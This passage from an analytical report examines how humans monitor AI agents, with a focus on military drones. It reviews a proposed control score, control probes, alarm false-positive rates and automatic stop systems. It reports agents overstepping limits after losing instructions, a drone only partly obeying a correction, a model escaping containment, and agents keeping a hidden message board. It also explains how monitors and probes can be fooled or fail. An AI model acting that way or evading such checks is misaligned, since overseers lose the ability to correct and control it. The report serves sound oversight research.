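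Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost in compaction. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Models with very large memories scored almost as well on their tasks after compaction, so a commander who looked only at results could miss the loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested several ways of summarising and found that none kept more than 28.6% of such instructions in its sample of real coding sessions.

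This happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails. Messages reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison show that she told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Yue noticed the problem quickly because deletion is easy to see, whereas in the bridge example nothing disappears from the human monitor's screen.

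Developers could remedy this cause of drift by storing orders separately and restoring them after every summary, much as a plant stores its target temperature outside the controller's log. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents on tasks that gave them a chance to overstep their limits. Agents never did so when the summary kept those limits, but did in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. Restoring orders would not help if the agent misreads them.

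### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Transfer to military agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People check a reliable system less when other tasks compete | Strong | The effect depends on divided attention, not on the kind of process |
| Monitors miss wrong results that look acceptable | Strong | Reviewers of coding agents did so directly |
| People who know the work notice more | Strong, from small groups | Advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners |
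| Automation hides a fault by compensating for it | Strong as a mechanism, of unknown size | An agent can keep its reports normal as well as its results |
| Detection falls within half an hour | Weakened | Logs keep the evidence available, and some monitors are busy |
| Alarms catch the faults they cover | Weakened | Designers can set fewer exact limits, and an enemy can falsify the inputs |
| A passive monitor needs time to rebuild a picture of the system | Weakened | Logs help, and so do pauses where the mission allows them |
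| Monitors notice a gradual change in how an agent interprets an order | Untested | Experiments with agents have used short tasks or finished work |
| Monitors notice that a correction has worn off | Untested | Researchers have measured the agents' behaviour, not whether people spot it |
| Monitors notice a failure spreading between agents | Untested | Vaid's experiments had no human monitors |

The untested findings relate most closely to control degradation, and a version of the bridge mission could test the first of them. Researchers could give some monitors only the agent's reports and give others an independent map as well, then record when each group first noticed that the drones had left the bridge. They would also need runs in which the agent had a good reason to move a drone, to see whether the map helped monitors recognise a fault or only made them object to every change of plan.

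## Can an automatic measure of control warn the human in time?

Software could make some of the comparisons that human monitors miss, such as between an agent's behavior before and after a correction. Sahoo's Control Quality Score would do this throughout a mission. It combines six measurements into one number from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and the surrounding software restricts the agent as the number falls. If it worked, a commander could learn that an agent was drifting without spotting it in the agent's reports.

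### Six measurements and one score

Each measurement targets one of the six ways in which control could weaken.

| Measurement | Formula | Terms | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | 1 − average *d* | *d* is the distance, from 0 to 1, between what an operator meant by an instruction and how the agent read it | 0.7 |
| Correction impact | (*a*/*b*)/*r*, at most 1 | *a* is the actual change in behaviour, *b* the intended change and *r* a target ratio | 0.6 |
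| Belief alignment | 1 − *g*/*G*, at least 0 | *g* is the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, and *G* the maximum gap | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility remaining | 1 − *u*/*B*, at least 0 | *u* adds up how irreversible each action so far was, from 0 to 1, and *B* is a budget set by the commander | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness | 1 − *s*/*S*, at least 0 | *s* is the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's status, and *S* the maximum time | 0.5 |
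| Swarm coherence | *k*/*M* | *k* of the *M* agents responded correctly to their latest test and are following their last orders | 0.7 |

The score is the lowest of the six, because Sahoo holds that control is only as good as its weakest part. An average could hide a serious problem. An agent that scored 1.0 on five measurements and 0.1 on the sixth would average 0.85, which counts as normal.

When the measure of control is above 0.8, the mission continues with routine monitoring. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on the agent more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it may only protect itself and hold its position, and needs permission for each action. Below 0.2, it goes into a safe state that planners chose in advance, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, for example by cutting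 off its tools, so the agent cannot plan around them.

The system also sends the agent small test commands, which Sahoo calls control probes. One might tell a drone to turn a secondary sensor slightly, or to report more often on a minor channel. The software then checks whether the drone did so promptly and correctly. A test has to look like an ordinary order, since an agent that could recognise tests might obey them and resist real orders. Control probes test the agent in much the same way that planted failures test human monitors.

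### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The numbers in the example are not based on experimental data. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5 points, and the commander confirms the drones' status every 15 minutes.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Irreversibility | Freshness | Swarm | Score |
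|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

At minute 23, false sensor data from the enemy leads three drones to conclude that there is a valuable target near the crossing. The score drops to 0.64, and the commander schedules more frequent status checks and sends the three drones a test command. At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score drops to 0.58, which limits every drone to reversible actions.

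At minute 33, the commander resets the third drone's disputed beliefs to neutral, and the drone rebuilds them from approved sources. An audit of the disputed beliefs' sources identifies the false sensor feed and flags it for all eight drones. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a scheduled status check at minute 45, and the mission returns to normal.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent with the scenario. At the start, a belief gap of 0.05 gives a score of 0.95, so the maximum gap must be 1. The score of 0.58 at minute 28 therefore means that the largest gap was 0.42. But by then the commander had rejected the target, while at least one drone still gave it a high probability of being real. If the commander's estimate was 5% and the drone's was 90%, the gap would be 0.85 and the score 0.15. At that score, all eight drones would have gone into the safe state and the mission would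 have stopped.

Sahoo attributes the drop at minute 28 to the correction that the drone absorbed, but the lowest measurement at that point is belief alignment. The drone carried out 0.4 of the correction, which divided by a target of 0.6 gives 0.67, above the alert level. Elsewhere in the scenario, a correction impact of 0.92 stays at 0.92, which implies a target of 1. With that target, the absorbed correction would have scored 0.40 and set off an alert. A target of 0.6 lets a drone leave most of an order undone without triggering the measurement designed to detect this.

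It is also unclear whether the commander would get a warning at minute 23. Belief alignment was 0.64, still above its alert level of 0.6, so a warning would come only if the drop in the overall score triggered an alarm. Designers could fix all of these problems by choosing consistent targets and thresholds, but the score's dependence on what the human monitor does would be harder to fix.

### When the monitor supplies the numbers

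Belief alignment compares the agent's confidence with the monitor's stated confidence. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a truck is a missile launcher. A monitor who has looked at separate evidence enters 30%, so the gap is 0.6 and the score falls to 0.4. A monitor who has only read the agent's report enters 90%, so the gap is zero and the score reaches its maximum of 1, even though this monitor has made no independent judgment.

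This could happen without carelessness. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that people's confidence converges when they make decisions in groups, and remains aligned when they later decide alone. If people's confidence also moves towards an AI system's, it can change without their judgement improving. Recording their own view first would help monitors only if they had another source to base it on.

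In the scenario, belief alignment falls in the same minute that the false data arrives. But if the commander stated a view only at the 15-minute status checks, the disagreement would first appear at minute 30.

Freshness has a similar weakness because it returns to 1 whenever the operator confirms the agent's status, even if they clicked "confirm" without reading the summary.

Interpretive alignment requires somebody to write down what each instruction meant. Sahoo describes how a panel of operators would do this in tests before deployment, but the score has to be updated during the mission, when a commander has little time to document every order. The measurement is also an average, so an agent that understands 19 instructions perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth scores 0.95, the same as the drones at the start of their mission.

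### How far test commands help

The software can measure correction impact only after a correction, which a passive monitor may not issue for hours. Until then, the score has to use an old value or omit the measurement. Test commands partly fill this gap by regularly giving the software small orders to check. They should detect an agent that has stopped responding, or one that has lost track of its situation and can no longer identify which sensor the order refers to.

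Test commands are less likely to catch correction absorption. Sahoo expects an agent to start ignoring minor corrections before it resists major ones, but it seems at least as likely to resist the major ones first. Turning a spare camera by a few degrees doesn't interfere with a drone's plan, so a drone could obey every such test and still resist an order to leave its preferred target. In the scenario, the drone's good response to a test command after its reset counts as evidence that corrections work again, but this evidence is weak because the order it had resisted was much larger.

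A more informative test would give the agent an order that conflicts with its goal, such as telling the drone to look away from its target for two minutes. This would interrupt the mission, and the enemy might move in the meantime. The software would also have to check again later, because Anthropic's replays suggest that an agent may follow a correction at first and drop it a few steps later.

Another flaw in the formula for correction impact is that it compares the size of two changes but ignores their direction. A drone that was told to fly a kilometre north but flew a kilometre south would score 1. Measuring how far the drone ends up from where it should be would solve this.

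### A budget that only runs down

Irreversibility adds up over a mission, so the remaining budget cannot rise by itself. At minute 33 the score was 0.71, so the drone had used 1.45 of its 5 points. For the score to reach 0.86 at minute 45, somebody must have cancelled at least 0.75 of those points or raised the budget to more than 10. Sahoo allows commanders to replenish budgets, but the scenario does not mention anyone doing so. Without replenishment, the score would have stayed at 0.71 or lower.

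Replenishing the budget raises the score without restoring control, since the irreversible actions have already happened. Long missions would need frequent replenishment. In the first 23 minutes, before anything went wrong, irreversibility remaining fell from 0.98 to 0.88. At that pace, it would fall below 0.6 after about an hour and a half, and the drones would lose the right to take irreversible actions. A commander who has to approve a new budget every 90 minutes may soon do so out of habit.

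Adding up the actions also misses some of the harm that the budget should prevent. Suppose an agent erases a server that has a backup, then erases the backup. Each deletion might count for only 0.2 points if the software assumes that the other copy still exists. The data would then be gone after using only 0.4 points of a budget of 5. To catch this, the software would have to score each action in light of earlier ones. A running total of irreversible actions would still be useful to a commander, but it would make more sense on a separate display than as part of a score for control.

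### How many alarms would be false?

Because the score is the lowest of six measurements, any one of them can cause a false alarm. Suppose each measurement falls below its threshold by chance in 5% of checks on a healthy agent, independently of the others. The chance that all six stay above their thresholds is then 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, so 26.5% of checks on a healthy agent produce a false alarm. With a check every 15 minutes, that is about 25 false alarms a day.

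Suppose that control is degraded in 1 check out of 200, and that the score detects 90% of those cases. In 10,000 checks, control is degraded in 50, and the score detects 45 of them. The other 9,950 checks produce about 2,636 false alarms, so only about 1.7% of alarms are true.

These rates are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones. The six measurements would probably not be independent either, since one bad sensor feed could lower several of them together. But even if all six were wrong in the same 5% of checks, only about 8% of alarms would be true, mainly because degraded control is rare. By the same arithmetic, control would be degraded in fewer than one in a thousand of the checks that raise no alarm, so the absence of an alarm is fairly reassuring.

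Designers of safety systems often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes as a "fail-safe approach." Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

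Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If monitors did the same with a score whose alarms were true 1.7% of the time, they would respond to about one alarm in 60.

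Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability in a simulated chemical-plant control room. In their first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, participants responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Participants differed widely, however. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, but three responded to nearly all.

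If a score caught 90% of degraded checks, but monitors responded to only 16% of alarms and couldn't tell true from false, they would act on only about 14% of degraded checks. Monitors might do worse, since alarms in the example are true much less often than in the experiment. However, participants in the experiment lost as many points for missing a fault as for responding to a false alarm. A commander who thinks a missed fault could kill someone may tolerate far more false alarms.

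In some studies, people don't adjust their responses so closely to how reliable the warnings are. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. The exact rate at which monitors of AI agents would respond to warnings is therefore hard to predict, although many false alarms are unlikely to help.

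When Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data, far fewer alarms went unanswered. This benefit did not depend on how much effort a check took, but did depend on how much other work people had. For an agent's monitor, the other data could be an independent map like the one in the bridge example. If each check took five minutes, checking 25 false alarms a day would take about two hours, which is feasible for someone watching one agent but impossible for someone watching a dozen.

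### Improving the odds

Designers could also reduce the false alarms that reach the monitor. The table shows how some changes would affect the 10,000 checks in the example, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Change | Degraded checks caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45 | 2,636 | 1.7% |
| Sound the alarm only after two bad checks in a row | About 41 | About 700 | About 5% |
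| Sound it only when two measurements are low | 45 at most | About 330 | 12% at most |
| Add an automatic follow-up test that confirms 90% of true alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones | About 41 | About 130 | About 24% |
| Cut each measurement's false alarms from 1 check in 20 to 1 in 1,300 | 45 | About 45 | About 50% |

Waiting for a second bad check takes 15 minutes, which could be too long if the agent is about to do something irreversible. Requiring two low measurements loses the main advantage of using the minimum, because a failure such as correction absorption might lower only one. The last change would give the best result, but a threshold that produces so few false alarms would probably also miss more real failures.

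The follow-up test looks most promising because it takes none of the monitor's time. It also fits Sahoo's design, in which a small drop in the score leads to more test commands before any restriction. But the follow-up test has to use different evidence from the original alarm, or it will repeat the alarm's mistakes.

Checking at riskier moments, such as just after compaction, would help too. If control were degraded in 1 of every 20 checks made then, about 15% of the alarms would be true, even if the measurements didn't improve.

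### Sahoo's defence, and enemies who want an alarm

Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements need calibrating on real agents and that the score cannot guarantee control. The main argument for the score is that tests before deployment are not enough. An agent might carry out 95% of a correction during certification but only 40% after hours of working with contaminated data, and nobody would know without measuring it during the mission. This is a good reason to measure responses to corrections, even if combining all six measurements turns out to be a mistake.

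The workload may be harder to manage. Operators would have to confirm status summaries, state their beliefs, replenish budgets and respond to alerts, and Sahoo wants researchers to evaluate these combined demands. The burden is worst when control is already weak. If eight drones each propose one action a minute at the level where every action needs permission, the commander has 7.5 seconds per decision. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds even with the shortest description.

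AI systems could do the routine monitoring and pass only serious problems to a person. They could read far more than a human monitor can, but someone would still have to check whether they were working, as with the alarms Bainbridge discusses.

An enemy could also lower the score deliberately, which Sahoo calls denial-of-governance. Feeding the drones strange data could trigger restrictions on agents that are working properly. Fake evidence that a good sensor is compromised could make a commander erase accurate beliefs. Imitating odd behaviour by one drone could make the others cut it off. At the river crossing, false data and one disobedient drone were enough to restrict all eight drones. They could still watch the river under that restriction, but a slightly lower score would have made them hold position and wait for permission.

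To make such attacks harder, Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved limits, and including these attacks in tests. Secrecy would help against an enemy who wants to push the score just below a threshold, but would do little against one who can push it close to zero. Varying the thresholds could also make it harder for monitors to learn what an alarm means.

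### Stops that do not wait for a person

An automatic stop does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a civilian example, a system that tracks the work of AI models across its research computers and can halt that work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they either raise an alert or pause the job themselves by sending its ID to the central system. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software checks its permission and blocks it. This can take up to 35 seconds because computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If the central system breaks down or somebody tampers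 with it, the software blocks all requests by default.

Some triggers are simple. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Detecting internet access is much easier than judging whether an agent has understood an order, so this trigger should raise fewer false alarms. Crossing the town boundary in the bridge example could also trigger an automatic stop.

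An incident two months earlier shows why the automatic stop needs testing too. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The alert and the acknowledgement both came early enough to prevent most of that run. A person who expects an automatic stop to work may not check that it has, so the alert should stay on until the system confirms that the agent has stopped.

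The 35 seconds also start only when someone or something decides to intervene. They exclude the time it takes to detect the problem, which was up to 15 minutes in September and can be much longer if nobody is monitoring the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that left notes for one another for months on a message board that staff did not know existed. The company said it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work and had since expanded its monitoring, which now escalates possible problems automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the ability to stop a model as one of several safeguards, alongside efforts to align models, isolate them and monitor what they do.

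### When stopping is unsafe

If a research model stops unnecessarily, the laboratory loses some computing time, so OpenAI can let its system refuse all requests whenever something breaks. But a military agent may be in the middle of a task that other people depend on. For example, if a network-defence agent stops after changing half of a unit's encryption keys, some of the unit's computers may be unable to communicate.

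Stopping the model also may not stop what it has started. A program that the agent launched may keep running, and a drone that was flying will still be in the air. Sahoo therefore calls for a safe state as well as an off switch. The suggested options are returning to base, holding position and powering down, but each can be dangerous. A drone that returns may show the enemy where its base is, one that hovers is an easy target, and one that powers down in flight will crash. If all eight drones at the river crossing returned to base, the enemy could cross unseen.

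A partial stop will often be safer. The network-defence agent could finish changing the keys but start nothing new, and a drone could keep its camera on the river but lose the ability to transmit targets. Another system or a human team could take over before the agent stops completely, but this requires people who are ready and know what the agent has been doing.

Planners would have to choose the safe response for each phase of a mission, because landing may be right during take-off and wrong over enemy territory. The software also needs to know which phase the mission is in. If it relies on the agent to report the phase, an agent that has lost track of its situation could trigger the wrong response.
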